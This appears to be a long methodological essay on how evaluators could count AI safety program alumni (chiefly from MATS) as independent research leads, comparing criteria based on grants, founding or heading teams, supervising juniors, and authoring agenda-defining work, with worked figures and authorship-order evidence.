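A grant can also help make someone a lead, by paying for staff and time. Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing an R01 grant led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Grant holders' later success is therefore poor evidence that the reviewers chose well. The criterion is still valid, because the question is who leads research now, whether or not they would have done so without the money.

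### A recommended wording

An evaluator could use the following rule for AI safety alumni:

An alumnus counts if they won a competitive grant within 24 months of the end of the program and the application names them as directing the research. For a grant to an organization, a public page naming them as director of the research is enough instead. The grant must pay for at least six months of one person's work on a stated research project, and must be running on the day of the count or have ended less than six months before. Stipends for study or career change, program extensions, and grants taken over from someone else do not count. Alumni in jobs where nobody applies for grants are marked "not applicable", and those whose records cannot be found are marked "unknown".

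The 24 months and both six-month limits are judgment calls. The six-month grace period allows for short AI safety grants, since a researcher waiting for the next one may still be leading research. If several people share the role of principal investigator, all of them count, but the evaluator should mark any grant on which a researcher shares the role with a former mentor.

This rule favors programs whose alumni go to universities and nonprofits or work on their own, especially programs that teach people to write grant applications or introduce them to funders. A program that sends its strongest researchers to AI companies will look weak, even if many of them later run teams there.

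## Founding or heading a research team

A rule based on grants misses people who run research at AI companies, because their funding comes from their employer's budget. An evaluator could instead look at who runs a team. One version of this criterion counts alumni who founded an organization, and another counts alumni who head a research team inside one, even if someone else founded it.

Some people meet both the founder rule and the team-head rule. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23, co-founded Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). He is its chief executive and, according to MATS, also leads its evaluations team. A co-founder who raises the money and runs the office meets only the first rule, and someone who directs ten researchers at Google DeepMind meets only the second.

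Heading a team is closer than founding one to the definition of an independent research lead, which requires directing research but not founding anything. But it's easier to check whether someone is a founder, because new organizations usually name their founders publicly, while a company can put someone in charge of a team without telling anyone outside.

### How many founders is 10%?

MATS has published its founder figure in several versions. The percentage is always about 10, but the wording changes who is in the count.

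In its call for applications to MATS 9.0, MATS said that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. It repeated this almost word for word in its call for autumn 2026. For summer 2026, MATS kept the cut-off year and the word "active" on an academic mailing list, but on the Effective Altruism Forum it dropped both and said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, in a paragraph that also gave a total of 446 fellows. When raising money for the program, Ryan Kidd said that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had founded AI safety "orgs or teams".

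To convert these percentages into headcounts, an evaluator needs the number of alumni who graduated before 2025, which the announcements don't give. A conference biography of Kidd, preserved by Longterm Wiki, puts the total at 213 scholars by April 2024, so there were at least that many. MATS counted 446 fellows around the end of 2025, and 98 of them had been in its most recent summer program, so at most about 350 graduated before 2025.

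| Who is in the 10% | Source | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-2025 alumni who co-founded start-ups that are still active | MATS, most calls for applications | 21 to 35 |
| Pre-2025 alumni who founded organizations or teams | Kidd, fundraising post | 21 to 35, including founders of teams |
| All alumni who co-founded start-ups | MATS, forum call for summer 2026 | About 45 |

Applying the 10% to the 631 alumni MATS now counts gives 63, up to three times the number the strict wording supports. The strict wording is also the fairest, because recent graduates have had little time to found anything. Kidd's version is hard to reconcile with the strict wording. If 10% founded either an organization or a team, the share who founded start-ups should be lower, unless hardly any alumni founded a team inside an existing organization. Somebody probably shortened the sentence without meaning to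 change the claim.

All these numbers count founders rather than organizations, so three alumni who start one company together add three to the total. MATS names six start-ups in the 9.0 call and six in the forum call, ending each list with "and more", so an outsider has too few names to check the total.

### What the alumni surveys add

MATS's 2024 alumni survey had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, which implies that MATS asked about 157 people. The survey mentioned founding in an open question rather than asking about it directly. Even direct answers would have been a risky guide to how many alumni were founders at this response rate, because people with good news are more likely to reply. For example, if 12 of the 157 were founders and ten of them responded, founders would be 14% of the respondents but less than 8% of the alumni.

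MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. According to an unsigned analysis of the results, the respondents were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. The analysis reports how many had published, received funding or joined an AI safety organization, but not how many had founded an organization or headed a team.

Mentors' predictions are no substitute for a record of founding or heading a team. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought nine of the 56 scholars they evaluated (16%) could found a new AI safety research organization. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that by December 2024, one of the scholars who stayed for the extension had co-founded such an organization, Decode Research. The mentors may still have been right, since they were judging ability, and founding also takes money, partners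 and the wish to do it. A count made less than a year after the program would also miss anyone who needed longer.

### What Apollo's founder credits MATS with

In *Marius Hobbhahn*, a MATS page about his time in the program, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have similar research interests and are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS he could get to know the others and watch their research progress before committing to anything.

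Hobbhahn's account is good evidence that MATS helped create Apollo, since he was there and gives a specific reason. It is weaker evidence that MATS made him a research lead, because he had published AI safety research online before he joined and credits the program with introducing him to colleagues rather than teaching him to direct them. A program's founding rate may therefore reflect how well it brings potential partners together as much as how well it trains researchers.

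In July 2022, before he joined MATS, Hobbhahn received a nine-month stipend of $30,103 for independent safety research, and ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes. MATS and the stipend's funder can both correctly count him as a founder they supported, but anyone who added up the founders reported by every program and funder would count him at least twice.

### Which founders count

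**Co-founders who don't direct research.** A founder rule that accepts every co-founder will pass some people who have never directed a research project, and MATS is about to train more of them. Its autumn 2026 cohort includes a new track for "entrepreneurial generalists". MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. That may well be true, and the track could be valuable, but a rise in MATS's founder figure after 2026 would not necessarily mean more research leads.

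Requiring a research organization does not solve this. *Applications for the 2027 Winter intake open on August 25th, 2026* describes a residency with a track for researchers who want to found a new agenda or organization. Founders can apply as a team, and only one of them has to show research experience or ability. The rule should therefore count only the co-founders who direct research.

"Co-founder" can be ambiguous. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he did not co-found MATS. He took part in the pilot, joined the staff afterwards, and later "refounded" the program with a colleague by setting up a separate nonprofit. But his Effective Altruism Forum profile lists him as a co-founder. Both descriptions are defensible, and coders who found different ones would reach opposite verdicts. They wouldn't have to settle who founded the program if the rule were based on who directs research.

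**Product companies.** Apollo evaluates models for AI companies and studies scheming, but it also sells software that monitors coding agents, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. A rule that excluded companies with a product would exclude Apollo's founders, even though its research continues. A better test is whether the person directs work on a stated research question, whatever the company sells. Someone who only manages product development would not count.

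Whether the company makes AI safer is a separate dispute. One critic, commenting on Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, predicted that young people encouraged to start safety organizations would typically end up selling AI companies training environments only vaguely connected to safety. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. An evaluator needs some limit on what counts as AI safety research, but should apply the same limit to founders and employees, so that a founder isn't rejected for work that would count if she did it at OpenAI.

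**Size and duration.** Anyone can register a name and put up a website in an afternoon. Requiring a team of at least two other people for at least six months excludes organizations that exist mainly on paper, without requiring the staff of an established institute. It also excludes some real leads, such as a founder who directs excellent research with one colleague. Lowering the minimum to one other person would include them, but it would also let in many more pairs of collaborators in which it is hard to tell who directs whom.

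The founders themselves should not count toward the minimum. Otherwise three friends with no staff could each claim to direct the other two.

The rule for founders should depend on whether the person still directs research, not whether their organization is still active. MATS counts only start-ups that are still active. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that both of MATS's original founders left early on, one of them to co-found the Center for AI Safety. Because MATS is still active, this test would continue to credit them for an organization they no longer run. Conversely, a founder whose organization has closed may now head a team elsewhere.

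In an invented program with 200 alumni, these choices could change the count as follows:

| Who counts | People | Share of alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Every co-founder | 20 | 10% |
| Co-founders who direct research | 12 | 6% |
| The same, with at least two other people for six months | 8 | 4% |
| The same, and still doing so on the day of the count | 6 | 3% |

The program could truthfully advertise any of these figures as its founding rate. If nine other alumni headed research teams they hadn't founded, none of the four figures would include them.

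### Why job titles mislead

Searching staff pages and professional profiles for words such as "head", "lead" and "manager" would be an unreliable way to find team heads at some of the largest employers of alumni. Until at least July 2025, Anthropic told applicants on its *Join the team* page that research and engineering hires "all share a single title", which was Member of Technical Staff. A later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits the sentence, but people still take the title. *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a repost of a Business Insider story, reports that a former chief technology officer joined Anthropic under it, and that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, moved from chief product officer at Anthropic to a technical staff role. OpenAI uses the title too. Its president, Greg Brockman, explained in 2023 that the company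 did not want to sort people into researchers and engineers.

A Member of Technical Staff could be a new graduate or someone who directs a large team, so a search by job title would miss the second person. It would also find the wrong people. The vacancies in Anthropic's *Join our team* include a "Communications Lead", who does no AI safety research, and a "Staff Research Engineer", where "staff" is a grade of seniority and doesn't mean that the engineer manages anyone.

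An organization chart is better evidence, but companies rarely publish one. Hiring notices can help because many name the team, and some name the person the new hire will report to. For example, the vacancy for a research engineer on Anthropic's "Discovery Team" shows that the team exists, and the evaluator can ask who heads it. Biographies on conference or mentor pages often say who leads what, as Hobbhahn's does, but people usually write these themselves.

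Reporting lines can also be misleading, because the person who conducts someone's performance reviews may not direct their research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Google has separate research managers and people managers, and that MATS tries to divide the work similarly. An evaluator who counted everyone with two direct reports would include the people managers and might miss the research managers. When the records are unclear, the best approach is to ask two team members who assigns their research questions and who decides when a result is ready to publish. Their answers should carry more weight than the alumnus's, who may want to be counted.

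### Whether AI agents count as team members

Research staff increasingly direct AI agents, systems that can do tasks such as writing code or running experiments with little help. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some companies had begun allowing AI assistance in coding interviews because employees have to use it all the time, and that researchers who did not learn to manage AI systems would be left behind as employers' needs changed. Agents should not count as team members, because almost any researcher could then pass the team-head rule by starting two of them, and the count would no longer reflect the shortage of people who can supervise others. But if one researcher with agents can do what used to take a team of four, a rule that requires two human team members will miss more and more real leads. Evaluators should identify those leads by the problems they choose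 and the work they publish, and should reconsider the minimum team size every year or two.

### A rule for founders and team heads

The same wording can cover founders and heads of existing teams:

An alumnus counts if, within 24 months of the program's end, they had directed the AI safety research of at least two other people for six months, and they still do so on the day of the count. Directing research means assigning the questions and deciding when the results are ready. The employer may be a company, nonprofit or university, and may sell products. Co-founders and AI agents do not count as team members. Any one of these is enough evidence: an organization chart, a team page that says who directs the research, a letter from the employer, or matching statements from two team members. A job title, the alumnus's own biography or a letter from the former mentor is not enough. If there is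 no acceptable evidence either way, the alumnus is marked "unknown".

The six months must fit inside the window, so the alumnus has to be directing the team by month 18. An evaluator can report founders and other team heads on separate lines, as long as nobody appears on both. The rule still needs a separate test of independence from the former mentor.

Counting people who head teams favors programs that send graduates to fast-growing employers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If a group of 30 researchers in teams of six triples, it needs ten new team heads, and some will be recent alumni who happened to be there. Founding, by contrast, can depend on slow growth. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that existing organizations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent, so new ones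 were needed. A program may therefore produce more founders in a year when its graduates struggle to find jobs.

Programs will do well under this rule if they admit experienced people or bring large groups together in cities with many funders and potential co-founders. Programs whose alumni start PhDs will do badly, because a doctoral student rarely heads a team within two years. Programs that train theorists who prefer to work alone will also do badly, even if other researchers later spend years on the problems those theorists set.

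## Supervising junior researchers

Employers told MATS in 2025 that they lacked people who could supervise juniors, so an evaluator could count the alumni who do. This measures the shortage more directly than counting grants or teams, because a grant holder may work alone and a founder may spend most days raising money, but somebody who supervises three juniors has made room in the field for three more people. Mentorship programs also publish the names of many of their mentors, so part of the evidence is easy to find.

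Heading a team usually involves supervision, but this criterion also covers people with no staff, such as an engineer at an AI company who mentors two fellows every summer. The criterion is difficult to apply because "supervising" can mean anything from choosing someone's research question to checking that they are on schedule.

### Four kinds of supervision

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows work 40 hours a week and should expect to spend at least one of those hours with their mentor. Streams, which are groups of projects under one or more mentors, differ in who sets the research question. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In another, the mentor proposes several projects, but fellows can pitch their own. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere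 first present projects, which fellows try out for about a week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones. Co-mentors can join, and some do as much as the primary mentor while others just attend meetings when needed.

**A part-time project lead.** AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, looks for project leads who want a team to work on their research questions, and expects them to spend at least 10 hours a week on the project. Mentors in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, also propose a project. They pick their mentees and supervise them for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months, while each mentee works 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR typically wants mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so people who still have a mentor can supervise others. It asks MATS scholars to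 propose a project close to their existing research, which will often be close to their own mentor's research too.

MATS employs research managers to help fellows and mentors finish their projects. Its job notice, *Research Manager*, says that they give feedback on papers and make sure there is a solid plan for completing the work. Applicants need two to five years' experience in some mix of fields, which can be project management and mentoring without any technical research. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, says that people often don't need to be great researchers to do the job well. The managers do seem to help, since in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* the median fellow and the median mentor each reported getting 10% more done because of them. But they advise on projects that fellows and mentors have chosen.

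AI Safety Global Society, a nonprofit that runs training programs, advertised for "research leads" for a fellowship on AI control, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. Each lead would spend about 10 hours a week for eight weeks guiding three to five fellows, helping to design their projects and reviewing the results. Candidates needed some technical research experience, in any field, and the ability to explain at least 30% of the research in one of two overviews of AI control. The organization was still applying for funding when it advertised the role. If the fellowship runs, someone could list "research lead" on a CV after about 80 hours of work.

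Counting only the number of juniors would rank the last of these above many MATS mentors, so it is better to measure how much research someone supervises, in junior-months. One junior-month is a month's work by one junior at 40 hours a week. A MATS mentor with three fellows for 12 weeks supervises 3 × 12 × 40 = 1,440 hours, or about 8.3 junior-months. A part-time project lead whose three mentees each work 10 hours a week for 13 weeks supervises 390 hours, or 2.3 junior-months. The advertised research lead would supervise 1.8 junior-months if they had four fellows working 10 hours a week.

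The table applies four possible thresholds to one round of each kind of supervision. The team sizes and the part-time juniors' hours are illustrative.

| Supervisor | Any junior, for any length of time | Two juniors for ten weeks | The same, with the final say on the question | 12 junior-months, with the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary mentor of three MATS fellows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but yes after a second cohort |
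| Part-time lead with three mentees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it would take six rounds |
| MATS research manager with several fellows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Advertised "research lead" with four fellows | Yes | No | No | No |

Everyone qualifies under the loosest threshold, including people who have never chosen a research question. The second threshold excludes the advertised post only because it is two weeks too short. The research manager still qualifies under the second threshold, but not if having the final say is required.

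### How many mentors are alumni?

MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't appear to publish how many of their mentors once attended such a program. To count them, an evaluator has to take the mentors from one round, look for their names among earlier participants and confirm each match with a biography.

At least one of the 23 mentors named in MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program had previously been a MATS fellow. MATS's alumni page lists Jesse Hoogland, who now directs the research organization Timaeus, as a fellow in the third program, two before the one in which he mentored. One in 23 is about 4%, but the true share may be higher because the alumni page features only selected people. The total is also slightly uncertain, since the retrospective elsewhere gives the number of mentors as 20.

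Mentors' biographies are a poor substitute for lists of participants. Ten biographies on MATS's mentor page, mostly of people who work on biosecurity, mention no fellowship at MATS, SPAR or AI Safety Camp. One of the ten, Gary Abel, lists four programs in which he has mentored, but people with long careers may not mention a summer as a trainee. If a biography doesn't mention a program, whether the person trained there should be recorded as "unknown".

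The task is bigger for SPAR. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, and the evaluator would have to check each project's mentors.

AI Safety Camp is easier because it publishes the names of both leads and team members. An evaluator can compare the leads of the 2026 camp with the team members of the 2025 camp, then add earlier camps to find people who took longer to return. The 2025 list usually puts the project's lead first among the team members, so the evaluator has to remove that name. Otherwise, if Chris Gerrby, who led a project that year, ever led another, he would look like a trainee who had become a lead. Some names are hard to match, such as "Dr Waku", who leads a 2026 project to create a YouTube channel. The rule also has to specify research, because the lead of a project like that could supervise a whole team without directing any research.

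Even a correct match doesn't show that the program made a trainee a lead. Chris Leong led an AI Safety Camp project on using AI to give wise advice, and according to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, he then continued the research as an ERA fellow. A rule should therefore count only supervision that starts after the program ends. An alumnus who has led a team may also still want a mentor.

### When a program appoints its own alumni

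The main objection to this criterion is that funders judge training programs by how many of their alumni supervise juniors, and a program can raise that number by appointing its own alumni as mentors. Suppose two programs each have 200 alumni, 10 of whom supervise juniors at work. The first program also fills 15 of its own mentor places with alumni, five of whom are among those 10. It now has 20 supervisors and the second program has 10, although the two groups of alumni were equally successful with employers. The first program could widen the gap by expanding, because a bigger cohort needs more mentors.

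MATS could do this. It takes about 300 fellows a year and has appointed alumni as mentors before. Besides Hoogland, they include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom MATS describes as "MATS alum and mentor", and Nina Panickssery, who attended in 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several MATS and SPAR cohorts. Appointing alumni is not improper, since people who know the program may well make good mentors.

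MATS doesn't choose mentors alone. For the winter of 2024–25, it asked 12 advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders to rate 87 prospective mentors from 1 to 10. Each application had at least three reviewers, except one that arrived late. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. Its breakdown by field adds up to 38 accepted mentors. Fellows also have a say, because they apply to particular streams and, in some streams, rank the projects afterwards.

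This is a fairly demanding selection, and an alumnus who gets through it has probably impressed people with no stake in MATS's statistics. But MATS picked the advisors, and Hobbhahn was one of the ten it later named. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded their ratings of themselves. MATS still makes the final decision. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, a job notice from September 2026, describes someone who finds and recruits mentors, collects evaluations from advisors and a selection committee, and proposes how many fellows each mentor should get, which MATS's leadership must approve. Returning mentors are judged partly on fellows' ratings, but new ones have none, and fellows can choose only among the mentors MATS has accepted.

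Another reply is that the supervision is real, whoever arranged it. If an alumna supervises three fellows well, the field has three more researchers with proper guidance. She may also get better at it, since MATS reported that its winter 2023–24 mentors improved their mentoring by 18% on average. These are good reasons for MATS to appoint alumni as mentors and for funders to value their supervision. But programs are still hard to compare, because a program with no mentor places to give its alumni can't get the same credit, however well it trains them.

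The simplest fix is to count only supervision outside the program the alumnus attended. Panickssery's work with SPAR would still count, but her MATS cohorts would not. Joseph Bloom, another MATS alumnus, has mentored for LASR Labs, which would also count. Hoogland and Hobbhahn would need evidence of supervision at their own organizations.

Some circularity would remain because programs rely on one another's judgment. SPAR, for example, uses a MATS scholar's experience as a standard for its mentors, which makes it easier for MATS alumni to qualify. An evaluator could exclude every training program and count only supervision at work or at a university, but that would discard much of the public evidence. It seems better to exclude only the alumnus's own program and require enough supervision that one part-time project can't determine the verdict by itself. The excluded supervision can go in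 a separate column, so that readers interested in the total supply of mentors can add it back.

### A threshold for supervision

A rule could read as follows:

An alumnus counts if, within 24 months of the program's end, they had supervised at least two juniors on AI safety research, for at least 12 junior-months in total. The alumnus must have had the final say on the research question and have supervised someone in the year before the count. If several people supervise the same junior, only the primary supervisor gets credit. Supervision for the program the alumnus attended, including its extension, goes in a separate column. A project list naming the supervisor, the juniors and their hours is enough evidence of the amount of supervision, but a junior must confirm who had the final say. A mentor page or a job title is not enough. An alumnus without adequate evidence either way is marked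 "unknown".

Twelve junior-months equals the minimum for a team head, which is two people doing research full-time for six months. Unlike a team head, a supervisor can reach it through separate projects with different juniors, and can still count as a lead between projects. Lowering the minimum to six junior-months would admit the MATS mentor in the table after one cohort, provided the mentor had not attended the same fellowship. A funder who needs an early result might prefer the lower minimum, but one good summer is weak evidence that someone can keep supervising.

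A supervisor can have the final say over a project without choosing its question. A good mentor may let a fellow choose it, so a rule that credited only supervisors who assigned the question would penalize some of the best mentors. The evaluator should ask the junior researchers, "Who could have turned this project down?" If they name the supervisor's own former mentor, the supervisor does not count as an independent lead.

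Crediting only the primary supervisor prevents several people from being counted as supervisors for the same fellow. In summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Either most mentors had a single fellow or many fellows had more than one mentor, and the co-mentoring arrangements make shared fellows more likely. Counting every co-mentor would make supervision look much more plentiful than it was.

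A count of supervisors also ignores how much supervision each one provides. MATS says Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 of its scholars, but under this rule someone who had supervised that many would count the same as someone who had supervised two. An evaluator who cares mainly about the shortage should publish total junior-months alongside the number of supervisors.

This rule favors programs whose alumni join employers that hire juniors or lend staff to mentorship schemes. It also favors experienced entrants, because 24 months is a short time to go from being supervised to supervising others. Research field matters too. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 11 of 18 prospective mentors in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Alumni of another program that trained interpretability researchers would have found it harder to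 become MATS mentors, even if they were just as able to supervise.

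## Writing work that defines an agenda

Under the authorship criterion, an alumnus is an independent research lead if they wrote a work that defines a research agenda, which could be a paper, a company report or a forum post. This could include a theorist who works alone, without a grant, staff or juniors, and who would fail every rule so far. Such a work is direct evidence that somebody chose the problems, but the evaluator still has to find out which author chose them.

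The evaluator judges the work as it stood when it appeared. A separate criterion, setting an agenda that others adopt, covers whether other people later cite the work or take up its problems. Separating the two lets the evaluator judge recent alumni, since a post from last month has not had time to attract followers.

### What makes a work agenda-defining

A work defines an agenda if it names a problem, explains what would count as progress on it, and lists questions that other people could start working on. Most research papers do only part of this. A paper that measures deception in five AI models names a problem, but if it ends with two sentences recommending tests on more models, it gives other researchers little to do except repeat the measurements.

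*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a well-known agenda. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it turned philosophers' concerns about advanced AI into a technical agenda with five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The 2016 paper is a poor case for testing a rule because most coders already know that it caught on. To avoid hindsight bias, coders should read a work without looking up its citations.

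*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a newer example. It identifies the problem that developers don't know the mechanisms by which neural networks produce their behavior. It defines understanding these mechanisms as being able to use knowledge of them to predict what a network will do, or to achieve some other practical goal. It then describes several ways methods could improve and explains which goals each would serve. For example, monitoring a model for one kind of behavior might require understanding the model on only a narrow range of tasks, while formally verifying its behavior might require understanding the model on all tasks.

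Some of the questions Sharkey and colleagues list are specific enough for a newcomer to start on. Researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts in a network's internal activity, but probes can pick up coincidental patterns. One question is how regularization, which discourages overcomplicated solutions, could help probes work on new data. Sharkey and colleagues also want methods that flag when a model acts for abnormal reasons. Current tools can show which features are active inside a model, but not which mechanisms are.

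The paper easily passes the content test. It is much harder to say who chose its problems, because it has 29 authors. They describe it as a synthesis of their views by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work and gave feedback. Perhaps no single person chose the problems. The people who get credit depend on the rule:

| Who gets credit | People credited |
|---|---|
| First author | Lee Sharkey |
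| Last author | Tom McGrath |
| Corresponding authors | Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai |
| Authors whose contributions the paper describes individually | Sharkey and Chughtai |
| Every author | All 29, including the MATS alumni Joseph Bloom and Jesse Hoogland |

The contribution statement credits Sharkey with managing the project and Chughtai with helping to frame it. Everyone else, McGrath included, helped to write and edit sections and gave feedback. The statement doesn't identify who conceived the paper, and its list of initials omits one of the 29 authors. Bloom, Hoogland and McGrath may well be leads for other reasons, but being listed on this paper isn't enough to establish that they are.

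### What first and last place usually mean

In many fields, the order of a paper's authors reflects their roles. According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), the first author in data visualization and human-computer interaction research typically contributed the most, the last author is the main supervisor, and the others are listed between them, usually by decreasing contribution. Some analysts divide credit by author order. The formula in *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) gives the largest share to the first author and the second largest to the last.

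*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) provides good evidence that first authors do the most writing. It estimated who wrote what in 411,808 papers from traces in their LaTeX files, the source code used to typeset many scientific papers. In larger teams, the last author wrote more than the authors in the middle. But the person who writes most of an agenda may be setting out someone else's ideas.

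Researchers are more often last author as they gain seniority. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, studied 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, the professors shifted from first toward last authorship until around the eighth year of their faculty careers, when the balance settled. However, only 70.1% of 2,036 professors with careers longer than six years had a smaller share of first-author papers in their second three years than in their first three. Physicists change more slowly. In *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, they were first or only author on about two-thirds of their early papers and about 20% by year 15, but were last author on at least half only after around 30 years.

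Still, being last author is weak evidence that a particular person is a leader. *Authority and Authorship* compared prolific medical authors who held leadership positions with those who didn't. The leaders were last author on 36% of their papers and the others on 24%. The leaders were middle authors on 53% of their papers, so a rule that counted only first and last authorship would leave out more than half of their work.

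### When the order is alphabetical

In some fields, authors list themselves alphabetically, which hides who did what. An evaluator can't always tell when this has happened, because an order based on contribution can be alphabetical by chance. If the order is unrelated to the alphabet and all the names differ, the chance is 1/*n*! for *n* authors, because only one of their *n*! possible orders is alphabetical. That is 50% for two authors, 17% for three, 4% for four and less than 1% for five.

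Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, applied this formula to five fields. In astronomy, robotics and ecology, 51% to 52% of author lists were alphabetical. Chance would give 50%, so hardly anyone was choosing alphabetical order on purpose. In mathematics and economics, 97% of lists were alphabetical.

The same reasoning gives the share of author lists that are alphabetical on purpose. If that share is *a*, the observed share of alphabetical lists among papers with *n* authors should be *a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*!. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) reports that 79% of two-author papers in theoretical physics are alphabetical. Solving 0.79 = *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 gives about 58%, close to the paper's figure of 56%. In a field like that, an evaluator who sees two names in alphabetical order learns almost nothing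 about who led the work.

When an AI safety paper lists four or more authors alphabetically, that is a good reason to ignore the order. With two or three authors, it is better to ask what the order means.

### Three ways to identify who chose the problems

**Author position** is free to check for almost any signed work and is most useful for finding people to investigate. If several authors are marked as equal contributors, all of them should be candidates. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that in biomedicine these marks mostly go to people at the front of the list, so looking only at the first name would often miss someone with an equal claim.

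The corresponding author, who answers questions about a paper, is another clue to who led it. In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) include papers with a first or corresponding author in Ireland because they expect much of the work, including the intellectual leadership, to have happened there. They call this criterion imperfect. Milojević estimated that in mathematics and economics, treating the first author as the lead would be wrong about 40% of the time, and using the corresponding author instead would lower that to around 24%. That error rate is still high for a list on which few people are real leads.

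Contribution statements are more direct evidence, because some of them name the people who conceived the research. In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain their method using a paper on wandering spiders. Only the first of that paper's three authors "conceived and designed the experiments". The last contributed materials or tools and helped to write the paper, so in this case it would be wrong to assume that the last author had the idea.

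Few contribution statements are this clear. Zhao and colleagues analyzed 141,550 papers in the PLOS journals, which require such statements, and found that on average 54% of a paper's authors were credited with conceiving and designing the experiments. Both authors had this credit in 5,651 of the 7,556 two-author papers, or 75%. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers had removed papers in which every author took part in every task. The credit also combines having the idea with designing the experiment, so someone could receive it for working out how to test another person's question.

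**Asking the authors** is slower but addresses what the evaluator wants to know. The evaluator can ask each co-author, "Who decided which problems went into this work, and who could have overruled that decision?" The evaluator should ask at least two people separately, since several authors may each remember the idea as their own. Someone who reports to the alumnus may give the alumnus too much credit, and a former mentor has a stake in the answer.

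The best method is to use the names on the works to find candidates, read any contribution statements, and ask co-authors when those statements don't settle who deserves credit. The number of messages should be manageable because few alumni write agendas. If 15 of a program's 200 alumni appeared on works that passed the content test, the evaluator would need to contact about 30 co-authors. Some won't answer, so more people will be marked "unknown" than under a rule based on author position, but that is better than crediting the wrong author.

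### Detecting a change of role from papers

Researchers who study scientific careers can't write to millions of authors, so they use publication records to infer when someone became a leader. They collect each person's papers from a database and look for a change in the person's place in the author lists.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the last author as the project leader and counts scientists as "established" once they publish their first paper as last author. To check for alphabetical lists, the researchers compared the real author lists with ten shuffled versions of each, and estimated that only 1.58% of papers were alphabetical on purpose. They also compared the change of role with contribution statements, in which scientists' share of conceptual work rose during the junior stage and reached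 60% or more by the time they became established.

This supports the method reasonably well in the natural sciences. But Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it. Way and colleagues included computer science, but first removed the journals and conferences that list authors alphabetically, which accounted for 15.4% of papers. They checked that this didn't remove any of the top machine learning conferences, so author order is probably informative in much of the published research closest to AI safety.

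In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) studied roles through contribution statements and trained a prediction model on 70,694 publications. This avoids relying on last authorship alone, but it needs many papers with comparable statements.

Mistakes in matching names to people can ruin any of these methods. In *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, Zhou and Sun (2024) looked at 5.8 million biomedical researchers who had at least one last-author paper. About 62% appeared to have published their first last-author paper in the same year as their first paper of any kind, which would mean that most of them began their careers as research leaders. Zhou and Sun attribute this to errors in the database. If it splits a senior professor's papers between two profiles, for instance,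 one profile can look like a newcomer who is already a last author.

Their evidence is that the problem was smaller where names were easier to match. Among researchers who became last authors within five years, about 40% of those with an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, had done so in their first year, compared with more than 70% of those without one. Even 40% seems too high for a real rate of early leadership. Some errors may remain, and on some papers the last author may not be the leader. Hao and colleagues used the same database but excluded anyone who started out as a last author, which removes many false newcomers along with any real ones.

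An evaluator with a few hundred alumni can avoid most of these errors by checking names by hand, but the method would still work badly for AI safety, partly because it is too slow. Hao and colleagues estimate that scientists who don't use AI take an average of 8.70 years to become established, and that the waiting times roughly follow an exponential curve. On that curve, only about 21% of those who eventually become established do so within two years of their first paper (1 − e^(−2/8.70)). A recent alumna who writes an agenda is also more likely to be its first or only author, so waiting for her to be listed as last author would miss her.

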